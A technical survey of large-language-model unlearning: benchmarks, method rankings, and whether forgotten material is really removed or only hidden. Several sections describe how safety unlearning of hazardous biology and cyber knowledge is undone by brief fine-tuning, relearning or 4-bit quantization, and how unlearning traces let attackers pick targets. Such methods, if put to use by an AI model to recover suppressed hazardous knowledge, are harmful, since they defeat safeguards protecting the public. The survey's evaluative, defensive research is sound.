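The TOFU benchmark, by Maini and colleagues (2024), consists of 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors, 20 for each. Pretraining doesn't cover these authors, so a researcher first fine-tunes a model on all the pairs and then makes it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The result is compared with a copy of the starting model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors. This is the comparison that data removal calls for, and it takes a tiny fraction of the compute of real retraining because only the fine-tuning is repeated. The test is less realistic, however, because a few passes over invented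 biographies at the end of training may leave a different kind of trace from a fact that appeared many times during pretraining.

TOFU scores general ability with "model utility", the harmonic mean of nine results. These come from applying three measures (the probability of the right answer, word overlap, and preference for the right answer over a wrong one) to questions about the remaining authors, real authors and world facts. A harmonic mean is close to zero if any of its parts is, so a model that fails completely on one group of questions gets a low score even if it does well on the others.

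MUSE, by Shi and colleagues (2024), uses real text. In its news task, the model has to forget 889 BBC articles from after August 2023, about 0.8 million tokens. The books task is the Harry Potter test, with a forget set of 1.1 million tokens. MUSE also provides retrained models for comparison, again repeating only the fine-tuning. The first four of its six criteria are that the model should not reproduce the text word for word, answer questions about its content, or reveal whether a passage was in the training data, and that it should keep its other abilities. The last two are whether the method still works with larger forget sets and with a series of requests.

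The retrained reference model never trained on the four Harry Potter books, but it scored 28.9 on the questions about them, presumably because the encyclopedia and general knowledge supply some of the answers. Gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO all scored 0, which is too low if the goal of data removal is to match a model that never trained on the books.

WMDP, the benchmark that Nathaniel Li and colleagues released with RMU, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The forget set for biology consists of the research papers behind the questions, and researchers usually check general ability with MMLU. WMDP tests knowledge from the model's general training, which makes it more realistic than TOFU in this respect, but there is no retrained model to compare against. Researchers aim for 25% on WMDP, the score expected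 from guessing among four options. A model retrained without the papers might score higher by reasoning from ordinary biology, so a score of 25% is evidence that the model no longer picks the right answers, but not that it resembles a retrained model.

### How the methods rank

Each new method used to come with its own choice of benchmark and metrics. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, put nine methods and the three benchmarks into a common software framework and compared eight of the methods on TOFU, with 20 authors to forget, a model of one billion weights and 27 tuning runs per method. Besides those described above, they included:

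- IdkNLL, which fine-tunes the model to answer "I don't know"
- IdkDPO, which teaches the same reply by preference training
- AltPO, which trains the model to prefer plausible but false answers that it has generated itself
- UNDIAL, which lowers the unwanted token's score in the original model's predictions and trains the model to match the result

The forgetting score in the table rises as the model shows less knowledge of the 20 authors. The privacy score is high when four membership inference tests give the same results on the model as on the retrained model. The utility score combines TOFU's model utility with the fluency of the answers. The last two columns are harmonic means.

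| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | All three | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
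| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

Gradient difference ranks last when the privacy score is included and first when it is left out. Without privacy, six of the eight methods score higher than the retrained model they are supposed to imitate, which is the scoring fault Yoon and colleagues objected to. (The paper gives the retrained model 0.58 in both rankings, but the harmonic mean of 0.31 and 0.99 is 0.47.) For data removal, the ranking with privacy is clearly better.

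The comparison is also unfair, because Dorna and colleagues tuned every method on forgetting and utility alone. They left out the privacy score because it needs a retrained model, which a developer would not normally have. Tuning this way favours settings that forget too much, which lowers the privacy score, so NPO's score of 0.06 may be partly due to the choice of settings. Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that this choice can change the ranking considerably and don't claim to have found the ideal procedure.

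Dorna and colleagues also tested the metrics. They trained 30 models on data that contained the target facts, sometimes reworded or in the form of biographies, and 30 on similar data without them. A good metric should give the first group higher scores. They measured how often each metric did so for a random pair of models, one from each group, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The metric based on preference for a right answer over a wrong one reached 0.95. ROUGE, the usual measure of word overlap, reached only 0.79, so it ranked about one pair in five wrongly.

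The most dependable metric overall was extraction strength, which measures how little of an answer the model needs before it can complete the rest. A model that completes a 20-token answer from its first five tokens scores 0.75. Extraction strength scored 0.92 for separating the two groups among the 60 models, and it held up fairly well when the researchers briefly trained unlearned models again or stored their weights with less precision. The membership inference tests separated the groups about as well, scoring from 0.81 to 0.93, but were much less stable under those changes. All these results come from a single small model on TOFU, so the same metrics may not do best elsewhere.

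### Forgetting against general ability in 2026

Batorski and Swoboda suspected that no single loss is best for every task, so they automated the search for losses. A language model with four billion weights writes ten loss functions as code. A program trains the target model with each one and scores the result, weighting forgetting and retained ability equally. It then returns the best losses and their results to the language model for revision. A run tries 65 losses and takes 10 to 20 hours on two graphics processors.

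On WMDP's biology questions, with a Llama 3 model of eight billion weights, the comparison came out as follows.

| Method | Accuracy on hazardous biology | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73% | 65% |
| Gradient difference | 27% | 26% |
| IdkNLL | 34% | 47% |
| UNDIAL | 35% | 45% |
| NPO | 27% | 51% |
| SimNPO | 25% | 44% |
| Loss from the search on WMDP | 25% | 53% |
| Loss from the search on TOFU | 33% | 62% |

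MMLU also has four options per question, so after gradient difference the model was close to guessing on both MMLU and the hazardous questions. Every method that lowered the hazardous score to 27% or less also lowered the MMLU score by at least 12 points. The loss function found on TOFU lowered MMLU by only three points, but left the hazardous score eight points above chance. The same loss function did badly on the Harry Potter test, where the model still scored 40.0 for reproducing the books, compared with 14.3 for the retrained reference.

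The two-point lead over NPO is weak evidence for the searched loss, because the search picked it from 65 candidates using the same kind of scores as the final comparison. However, Batorski and Swoboda tuned SimNPO extensively on TOFU, and it still trailed their own result there. There is stronger evidence that the ranking of the methods changes from task to task. SimNPO kept twice as much ability as NPO in the Harry Potter test but less than NPO on WMDP.

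Any such table also shows each method at only one setting. Each method can be made to forget more, but with more damage to the model's other abilities, and a different setting might have reversed the order of two neighbouring rows. Shkabrii and colleagues therefore tested about 2,400 settings of seven methods, including their own, PINT, on eight benchmarks, using around 2,000 hours on H100 graphics processors. They then compared the best ability that each method retained at every level of forgetting.

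PINT starts from the observation that a model can only recite a text if its internal vectors carry information about the next token. It penalises the statistical dependence between the two. Take m positions in the forget text. Let K be a table of similarities between their vectors, from 1 for identical vectors to nearly 0 for distant ones, and let L be a table with 1 where two positions have the same next token and 0 elsewhere. After centring K, so that each of its rows and columns averages zero, the penalty is

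HSIC = (1/m²) · (sum over all pairs i, j of K_ij · L_ij)

HSIC stands for the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion. Suppose there are four positions, two followed by "florist" and two by "doctor". If the two florist vectors coincide, the two doctor vectors coincide, and the pairs lie far apart, the penalty is 0.25. If each florist vector instead coincides with a doctor vector, the penalty is 0. It is also 0 if all four vectors coincide, which is the collapse that RMU is designed to produce, but PINT does not require this. A second term keeps the vectors for the retain set close to those of the original model.

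Shkabrii and colleagues prove a bound on how much of the forget text the model can still predict:

(share of tokens predicted correctly) − (share expected from guessing) ≤ C · √HSIC

Guessing accounts for about 1% on TOFU. C is larger when the model's predictions change abruptly between nearby vectors, and it can grow during training, so the bound may not fall even when HSIC does. In the experiments, the product stayed below its starting value throughout. The bound applies only to the forget text as written, not to a reworded question or the same fact in another document.

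In the invented-people test, PINT also reduced the model's accuracy on occupations to nearly that of guessing, but the model still got 97% of the university subjects right. Shkabrii and colleagues score each method across all eight benchmarks, using models of one to seven billion weights. A score of 1 means that the method reaches the target without any loss of ability. PINT averaged 0.95, and the best other method averaged 0.90. On two of the benchmarks, another method beat PINT by more than 1%.

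PINT outperformed the alternatives by the widest margin on poisoned data. A model with 2.7 billion weights had trained on sequences with random noise added to their input, and the noise left a trace that a statistical test can detect. PINT made the trace undetectable while keeping 91% of the model's ability to predict ordinary text, compared with 63% for the best alternative. This is probably the most convincing result, because the test checks directly for the influence of particular training examples, and the correct outcome is known without retraining.

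The MUSE news task was harder. No method reduced the model's knowledge of the articles to the level of the retrained reference without losing at least a third of the model's ability on other questions. When the aim was only to stop the model repeating the articles word for word, PINT kept 91% of that ability, gradient ascent 83% and RMU 68%. In Batorski and Swoboda's comparison, gradient ascent had kept none of it on the same benchmark. Different settings probably explain the gap. Gradient ascent, the oldest method, seems to work much better than its reputation suggests when it is tuned carefully and stopped before the model collapses, at least where verbatim text is the only concern.

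A model can also score well on general ability when its answers about the forgotten subject are damaged. In the TOFU benchmark, one invented author's parents are a florist and a game developer. A model that had forgotten two authors with PINT said they were an actor and a professor of literature. The retrained reference model also invented occupations, a doctor and a military officer, so an answer like this counts as successful data removal on TOFU. With 20 authors to forget, though, some of PINT's answers were gibberish at a moderate setting, and most were empty at a strong setting.

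Unlearning takes little computation. Making a model forget the four Harry Potter books took about 30 minutes with gradient ascent, 80 minutes with PINT and two hours with NPO, on two graphics processors. This makes it feasible to work on larger models, and Shkabrii and colleagues applied PINT to Llama 3 with 70 billion weights. Accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell from 53.0% to 27.6%, and on MMLU from 75.2% to 75.0%. They ran no other method at that size, so it is unclear how much of the good result is due to PINT, to the larger model, or to cybersecurity being easier to separate from the rest of what MMLU tests.

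## Is the forgotten material gone or only hidden?

A model's refusal to answer does not show that unlearned material is gone, because an instruction alone can produce refusals. In *DUET*, Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2026) put an instruction before each question, telling the model to respond as if it had never known about Harry Potter. The weights stay the same, so the answers can come back as soon as someone deletes the instruction.

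Wrong answers are also weak evidence that the material is gone. In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights on invented personal records and then applied several unlearning methods. After gradient ascent, the model gave almost no right answers in its own words and was useless for other tasks, but it still picked the right answer out of four 59% of the time. After NPO, it picked the right answer 95% of the time. A model trained without the records did so 11% of the time.

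### What a relearning test measures

A relearning test briefly trains the unlearned model and measures how quickly the removed material returns. Any model can learn the material with training, so the speed is informative only when compared with that of a model never trained on the material. If the unlearned model is much faster, its weights probably still contained most of what it needed to reproduce the material.

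The test can also mislead if the model is trained on the same facts it is later asked about. Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided this by splitting the forget set into two parts with as little information in common as possible. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) follow the same design in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They unlearn the whole forget set, train on 80% of it, and ask about the other 20%. With home addresses, this would mean training on some of the removed addresses and asking for others. A model that gives those other addresses must already have had them, since they were not in the training text. According to Xiao and colleagues, Deeb and Roger found recovery rates above 88% for leading unlearning methods.

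Fast recovery during further training is good evidence that the material was still in the model, but slow recovery shows only that this particular training did not bring it back quickly.

### Matching behaviour without matching weights

Common unlearning methods mostly train a model to give different outputs. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, asked what would happen if this succeeded completely. They trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and chose Korean as the ability to remove. They also trained an "oracle", a model of the same design, on only the English.

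They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's next-token probabilities on both English and Korean text. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and the loss was the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL = sum over all tokens v of p_oracle(v) · log( p_oracle(v) / p_student(v) )

The loss is zero only when the two models give every token the same probability. It fell almost to zero, so the bilingual model now behaved like one that had never seen Korean. Lee and colleagues also distilled the oracle into a second student that started from random weights, and its loss fell almost to zero too.

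Finally, Lee and colleagues trained both students and the oracle on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual student recovered the language quickly. The student that had started from random weights learned it at about the same pace as the oracle. The result was the same for arithmetic, where the models had to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division, and it held at every learning rate tested.

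The two students gave nearly identical outputs, but their weights differed, and a training step depends on the weights. This does not undermine the retrained model as a standard for data removal, because the formal definition covers every set of possible weights. That includes the set of weights that produce good Korean after brief training, so the formerly bilingual student fails it. The result is a problem for the looser definition of Yoon and colleagues, which lets a researcher measure distance by outputs alone, because the formerly bilingual student would pass such a test almost perfectly.

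The models were very small, though, and Korean made up half of the training text. A single address might behave differently from a whole language.

### Unlearn, add noise, distil

In practice a developer has no oracle, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher. They made the teachers with gradient difference, RMU and maximum entropy, which trains a model to give every token the same probability on the forget text. They then distilled each teacher into a student with random starting weights. The students relearned the removed ability much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as the oracle.

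The likely reason is that the student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so it cannot copy an ability that no longer affects them. The student does, however, inherit the teacher's flaws. The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic, where the teacher got only 62% of the additions and subtractions right and still solved 6.8% of the multiplications and divisions. With maximum entropy, the figures were 80% and 1.3%.

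Distillation does not help in this way if the student starts from the old weights. Zhong and colleagues also use distillation, training the original model to copy the refusals that their instruction produces. This is an improvement, because deleting the instruction no longer restores the answers. But their student, like the bilingual model above, starts from weights that contain the material, so it would probably relearn the material quickly.

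A student with random starting weights has to learn everything else again, which takes about as much computation as a new training run. Lee and colleagues therefore propose a compromise, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which has three steps:

1. Unlearn the material with an ordinary method, to obtain weights θᵤ.
2. Make a damaged copy with weights (1 − α)θᵤ + αβN, where N is a set of random weights like those of a new model.
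3. Distil the unlearned model into the damaged copy on ordinary text, until the copy regains 95% of the teacher's performance on the abilities to keep or has gone through the training data once.

α sets the amount of damage and β the size of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.2 plus 0.06 times a random number. α = 0 leaves the unlearned model as it was, and α = β = 1 gives a fresh start.

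More damage made the model more resistant to relearning but lengthened the repair. For Korean, α = 0.2 already helped, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires labels for all of it.

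The saving in computation may be smaller than this suggests, though the saving in labels is more certain. Lee and colleagues count training steps, but in distillation the teacher also processes the text. By the rule of six operations per weight and token, that adds about a third to each step, so 60% to 80% of the steps would take 80% to 107% of the computation. Even at 60% of the steps, applying UNDO to the small Llama model would take about 900,000 times as much computation as the fine-tuning run of 10 million tokens. UNDO makes most sense for a developer who already plans to distil a large model into a cheaper one and can unlearn the material first.

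The evidence on a realistic model is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2, a Google model with two billion weights, and tested it with seven kinds of relearning on WMDP's hazardous questions. The model relearned more slowly than after ordinary unlearning, but its MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. They suspect the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. This is plausible, but they did not run a longer repair on that model.

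### Which changes survive relearning?

Xiao and colleagues looked for a remedy that takes less computation in the vectors inside the model. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. In Llama 3 with eight billion weights, a few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation in the forget set. Unlearning moved the vectors mainly along these directions. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of that movement, but it reversed much less of the movement along the minor directions.

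They derive an approximate formula for the share of the change that relearning reverses along direction k:

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c σₖ² T)

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction, T is the number of relearning steps, and c is a constant. If cT = 3, a direction with variance 1 recovers 95% of the change, while one with variance 0.01 recovers only 3%. The derivation treats the model as approximately linear and assumes that the relearning text varies in the same dominant directions as the forget set.

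Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), subtracts the dominant directions from the vectors before computing the unlearning loss. They add it to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which changes the outputs of feed-forward layers until they no longer point in their original direction. They also test it with CIR, an earlier technique by Sondej and Yang (2025) that removes dominant directions from the gradient instead. The table shows percentage accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions.

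| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 (no unlearning) | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 49.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 | 60.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

The last row is a strong result, with little recovery and almost no loss on MMLU. But most of the gain comes from CIR. MCU alone lowers the accuracy after relearning by less than four points, and adding MCU to CIR lowers that accuracy by another 5.6 points. Since both techniques avoid the dominant directions, the results support the explanation better than they support MCU in particular.

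### How rounding can undo unlearning

Hidden material can also return without any training. Developers often quantize a model, which means storing its weights at lower precision to save memory. If quantization rounds each weight to the nearest 0.1, and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, both values become 0.5 and the change is lost.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give the rounding step for a block of weights stored with N bits each:

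step = (largest absolute weight in the block) / 2^(N−1)

If the largest weight is 0.8, the step is 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.00625 at 8 bits. At 8 bits the two weights above become about 0.519 and 0.538, so most of the change survives. *QUAIL* (2026) explains that an update smaller than half a step may well leave a weight in the same rounding interval. If the weights are spread evenly, an update of 0.02 with a step of 0.1 would leave a weight in the same interval about 80% of the time.

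Unlearning updates are usually small because developers want to protect the model's other abilities. Zhang and colleagues note that common benchmarks use learning rates of 10⁻⁵ or less, while Meta trained the small Llama 3 model with a peak rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴. Losses on the retain set also keep the weights close to their old values.

In experiments on the MUSE benchmark, models unlearned with a retain loss kept on average 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision, but 83% when their weights were rounded to 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits changed little. In the Harry Potter test, a model unlearned with one version of gradient ascent scored 13.0 for reproducing the books at full precision and 75.6 at 4 bits, where the original model scored 85.3. The score of a model retrained without the books went from 14.3 to 13.6, so rounding did not increase reproduction of text the model had never learned.

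Other methods vary widely in how well they withstand rounding. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that 4-bit rounding raised the same Harry Potter score from 0 to 71 for SimNPO, but lowered it from 11 to 8 for RMU. RMU changes only a few layers, which may make its updates large enough to survive rounding. But RMU did badly in Xiao and colleagues' relearning test, so a method that withstands rounding can still leave the material in the weights.

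Zhang and colleagues proposed a remedy called SURE, which uses a higher learning rate but changes only the parts of the model with the largest gradients on the forget set. Combined with gradient difference at 4 bits, SURE cut the score on questions about the books from 33.7 to 4.8. It also cut the score on a truthfulness test from 32.7 to 0.2, which makes this version hard to recommend.

Unlearning by later methods holds up better when the weights are rounded to fewer bits. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) trains an adapter to do the unlearning and merges it into the weights before rounding, which made the unlearning much more robust at 4 bits. *KUDA* (2026), which changes the model's internal representations, found no consistent recovery of the forgotten material at 8 or 4 bits, though general ability fell somewhat at 4 bits.

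Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, simulate rounding during unlearning. They apply it to the weights where a small change most affects forgetting relative to retained ability, and update only the layers that matter most for forgetting. On the MUSE news task, 4-bit models unlearned with NPO and a retain loss scored 51.4 on questions about the removed articles, and this method lowered the score to 34.3. Zhang and colleagues' retrained model scored 36.0 at the same precision, so the method forgets about as much as it should. However, it scored only 37.2 on questions the model should still answer, compared with 46.5 for the retrained model. A developer who serves a 4-bit model therefore has to test that version for both forgetting and general ability.

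### Traces of unlearning

Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, tested whether an observer can tell that a model has undergone unlearning. They applied NPO and RMU to four models with 7 to 34 billion weights, then trained a small classifier to distinguish the original models' outputs from those of the unlearned versions. The classifier was over 90% accurate even on questions unrelated to the forgotten subject. For RMU, it was much more accurate with the vectors just before the model's final output than with the text alone. Unlearning was easier to detect in larger models.

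An attacker could use such a trace to choose which published models to target with relearning. But the classifier in this set-up learns from labelled outputs of both versions, which an attacker may not have. The trace also doesn't show that the material remains, because a model retrained without the data would also differ from the original, and a classifier might detect that difference.

### Secrets outside the model's answers

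All these tests examine a model by itself, but many products use it as an agent that reasons in steps, searches documents and queries databases. Yu and colleagues built K-Bench to test whether information is gone from the whole system. They invented 5,000 people, each with a date of birth, address, occupation and employer, and marked 1,000 of them for forgetting. In each experiment, the information to be forgotten is in only one place: the weights, the prompt, a searchable text collection or a database. A question counts as a leak if that information appears in the agent's reasoning, tool calls, tool results, retrieved passages or final answer, or in a summary requested afterwards.

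When the secret was in the weights of an unmodified Llama 3 agent, the final answers revealed it for 15% of questions, but answers and summaries together revealed it for 68%. When the secret was in a database, a filter called StaR reduced leaks in the final answer from 83% to 46% of questions. The total did not fall, because the database result still contained the secret for 86% of questions, the same as before.

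When the secret was in the prompt, text collection or database, the agent leaked it on 22% to 86% of questions, while tests of the weights alone found nothing. No unlearning method was active in these runs, so the figures do not measure failed unlearning. The sensible response to a leak from a database is to delete the record. The seriousness of a leak in a tool result also depends on who can read it, since many products don't show tool results to users. K-Bench argues that a test that finds nothing in the weights cannot support a claim about the whole product.

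Yu and colleagues also tested 20 published unlearning methods on secrets stored in the weights of three models, and none was shown to remove them. The methods ranked differently from model to model. FLAT, the best on Llama, made the agent collapse on the other two. Sixteen methods counted as collapsed on Llama, compared with five on Qwen 3.5. The Llama figure overstates the damage because the unmodified Llama agent already failed to finish nearly half of its runs, and the threshold for collapse was 50%.

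### When hiding is enough

ECO, the most successful approach in K-Bench, leaves the weights unchanged. It detects questions about a protected person and replaces the name with noise before the model processes it. With a seven-billion-weight Mistral model, it reduced the share of questions that leaked information from the database from 83% to zero, and the agent continued to work normally. This is output suppression, which may be enough for a company that runs the model on its own servers and only has to prevent disclosure, because its users cannot switch off the filter or train or round the weights.

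The company still can't claim to have removed the data, and it can undo the suppression by accident. Xiao and colleagues cite a finding by Fan and colleagues (2025) that fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can reverse unlearning. So a hosting company that lets customers fine-tune its model, or that moves to 4-bit weights to save money, has to test again whether the unlearning holds.

Once a developer publishes the weights, none of these controls works, because anyone can run the model without the filter, fine-tune it or store it at 4 bits. An address then stays hidden from the public only if a little training can't recover it from the weights. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the models that came closest to this had been trained again from random or heavily damaged weights, which took nearly as much compute as retraining.

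## Can training be arranged so that later removal is easy?

If keeping removed material out of a finished model means retraining it almost from scratch, preparing for removal during the original training may be cheaper. One way is to control which weights a document can influence, so the developer later knows which weights to retrain or delete. Another is to leave a whole subject out of the training data.

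### Splitting the data into shards

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues introduced the best-known method of the first kind in *Machine Unlearning* (2019). They named it SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. It works as follows:

1. Divide the training data into shards, with each document in only one of them.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, one slice of the shard at a time, and save the weights after every slice.
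3. Answer a question by running all the models and combining their outputs, for example by a vote.
4. When a removal request arrives, delete the document from its shard and retrain that shard's model from the last weights saved before the document came up.

The other models never trained on the document, so the result meets the formal definition of exact unlearning.

With 20 equal shards, one request affects 5% of the data. Now suppose that 20 requests arrive for documents chosen at random. A shard escapes each request with probability 0.95, so the average number of shards to retrain is

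20 × (1 − 0.95²⁰) ≈ 12.8

or 64% of the data. Handling the requests one at a time would take 20 runs of 5% each, as much as training on everything once, so it pays to save them up. But a batch of 60 requests already affects about 19 of the 20 shards, and little of the saving is left.

Slices reduce the amount of retraining. *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* (2024) calculates that if training goes through each document only once, about half of a shard's run has to be repeated on average. One request then requires repeating about 2.5% of the original training. With very fine slices, the batch of 20 would require about 37% instead of 64%.

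For a large generative model, retraining on even one shard takes a lot of computation. A twentieth of the small Llama model's training data is 750 billion tokens, and training on it takes 3.6 × 10²² operations, or 75,000 times as many as the fine-tuning run of 10 million tokens. The developer also has to run 20 models for every answer. This probably takes more computation overall than retraining, because a popular model answers questions all day and the developer gets removal requests only now and then.

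The answers are also likely to be worse. *CodeUnlearn* (2024) argues that isolated shards suit language models poorly because the models' performance depends on complex relations across the data. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) adds that the models differ more from one another as the number of shards grows, which lowers the quality of their combined answer. For example, if a fact appears in a single shard, only one of the 20 models learns it, and the other 19 can outvote that model.

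Some variants avoid some of the drawbacks of sharding by applying it only to the fine-tuning data. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) builds a SISA-like system using fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. Adapter Partition and Aggregation, a method by Hu and colleagues (2024) for recommendation systems, also answers as fast as a single model, though *DP2Unlearning* criticises its heavy memory use and poor scaling to large datasets. Such variants could help a company that fine-tunes a model on customer records and has to delete some of them. They can't remove an address that the underlying model learned in pretraining, because the guarantee covers only the data in the shards.

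### Leaving a subject out of the data

A developer who knows in advance that a model should not learn a subject can filter it out of the training text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with the biology behind the WMDP questions. The first stage of their full filter flagged any document containing at least two key terms from a list that a language model had extracted from 24,453 papers on the subject. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier judged whether the flagged documents were actually about the subject.

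They then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and discarded every document that the keywords caught, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used the classifier only for the last 50 billion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the classifier used 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 H100 processors.

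To test how durable the removal was, they fine-tuned the models on the same papers that had supplied the keywords. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the models protected after training. They had protected those models with circuit breaking, a method related to RMU that trains adapters to make the model's internal vectors for harmful text perpendicular to their original direction. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions unchanged.

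O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right, far more than guessing would. So they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and also tested the models without showing them the options. The filtered models scored no better than chance on this second test, and lost no measurable ability in other subjects.

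Filtering therefore takes far less computation than UNDO, which needed most of the computation of retraining to reach a similar resistance in small models. But the 300-million-token attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, so the computation required would stop few attackers. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training text to be harder to obtain, since the WMDP questions and papers cost over $200,000 to assemble. This seems reasonable for dangerous biology, but less so for a subject with plenty of public text.

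Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a paper's abstract along with a question about it, the models answered well. An agent with a search tool can find such text itself. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented it from using the abstract to answer, but no combination of defenses withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and the abstract.

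These results about knowledge may not extend to behaviour. Other researchers have filtered toxic text out of training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into producing toxic text than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs precise information from a few documents to answer questions about virology, but can produce rude text without such documents.

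### Confining a subject to marked weights

Filters that use little compute make many mistakes. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are on target. A stricter threshold would keep more harmless text but also miss more dangerous text. Shilov and colleagues therefore train the model on everything and try to control where it stores knowledge of the unwanted subject.

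Their method, selective gradient masking, refines gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024. Before training, the developer reserves a few weights in every layer for the subject. In a model with 254 million weights that was to lose biology, these belonged to one of the 32 attention heads (parallel units of the attention part) and 64 of the 4,096 key-value pairs in each feed-forward layer. The training program then treats three kinds of text differently:

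| Text | Calculation of the prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Uses the whole model | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as something else | Treats the reserved weights as zero | Ordinary weights only |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | Uses the whole model | All weights |

For biology text, the program computes every gradient but sets those of the ordinary weights to zero before updating the model. With plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1, a reserved weight with a gradient of 0.3 falls by 0.03, while an ordinary weight with a gradient of −0.2 stays the same. Text labelled as something else trains the ordinary weights to work without the reserved ones. After training, the developer sets all the reserved weights to zero, which removes the model's knowledge of biology without further training. A copy saved before this step still has that knowledge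 and could go to trusted users, such as medical researchers.

The older version of gradient routing blocks the gradient at the model's activations instead of at its weights. This distorts the gradients of other weights and still lets biology text change the value matrices. Shilov and colleagues think this is why the older version did worse in their tests.

The method is useful mainly because what the model learns from mislabelled biology text still tends to end up in the reserved weights. Once those weights hold most of the model's knowledge of biology, they contribute much to its predictions on an unlabelled biology article, so training on the article changes them more than training on other text does. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring the gradients. Filtering lacks this advantage, because the model learns normally from every document the filter misses.

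They measured the effect of wrong labels by training a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removing its ability in Spanish. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After they removed the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the ordinary weights. The leak was smaller in larger models, but the largest model tested had only 64 million weights.

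With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the method suppressed Spanish almost as well as a perfect filter, but the model's English was only as good as that of a model 80% of the way through training on filtered data. A filter that missed 1% of the Spanish gave better English than the method but left more Spanish in the model.

The biology test used 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with topic labels from Wikipedia's own classifier. One filter removed only the biology articles, and a stricter one also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. At the same level of general ability, selective gradient masking left the model worse at predicting biology text than either filter did. It also preserved more knowledge of the neighbouring sciences than the strict filter did, but it made training 5% to 6% less efficient.

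The results were closer on the relearning test, in which Shilov and colleagues measured how much biology text each model needed before it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything.

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU after training | 13 million |
| Filter for biology only | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

The unfiltered model had trained on about 137 million tokens of biology, so the last two models needed two thirds of that amount to catch up. This is strong evidence that little biology was left in them. It does not show that masking resists relearning better than strict filtering, and part of masking's resistance may come from producing a slightly weaker model. Masking's advantage is that the model keeps more of its other knowledge when the labels are imperfect.

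### When confinement harms the rest of the model

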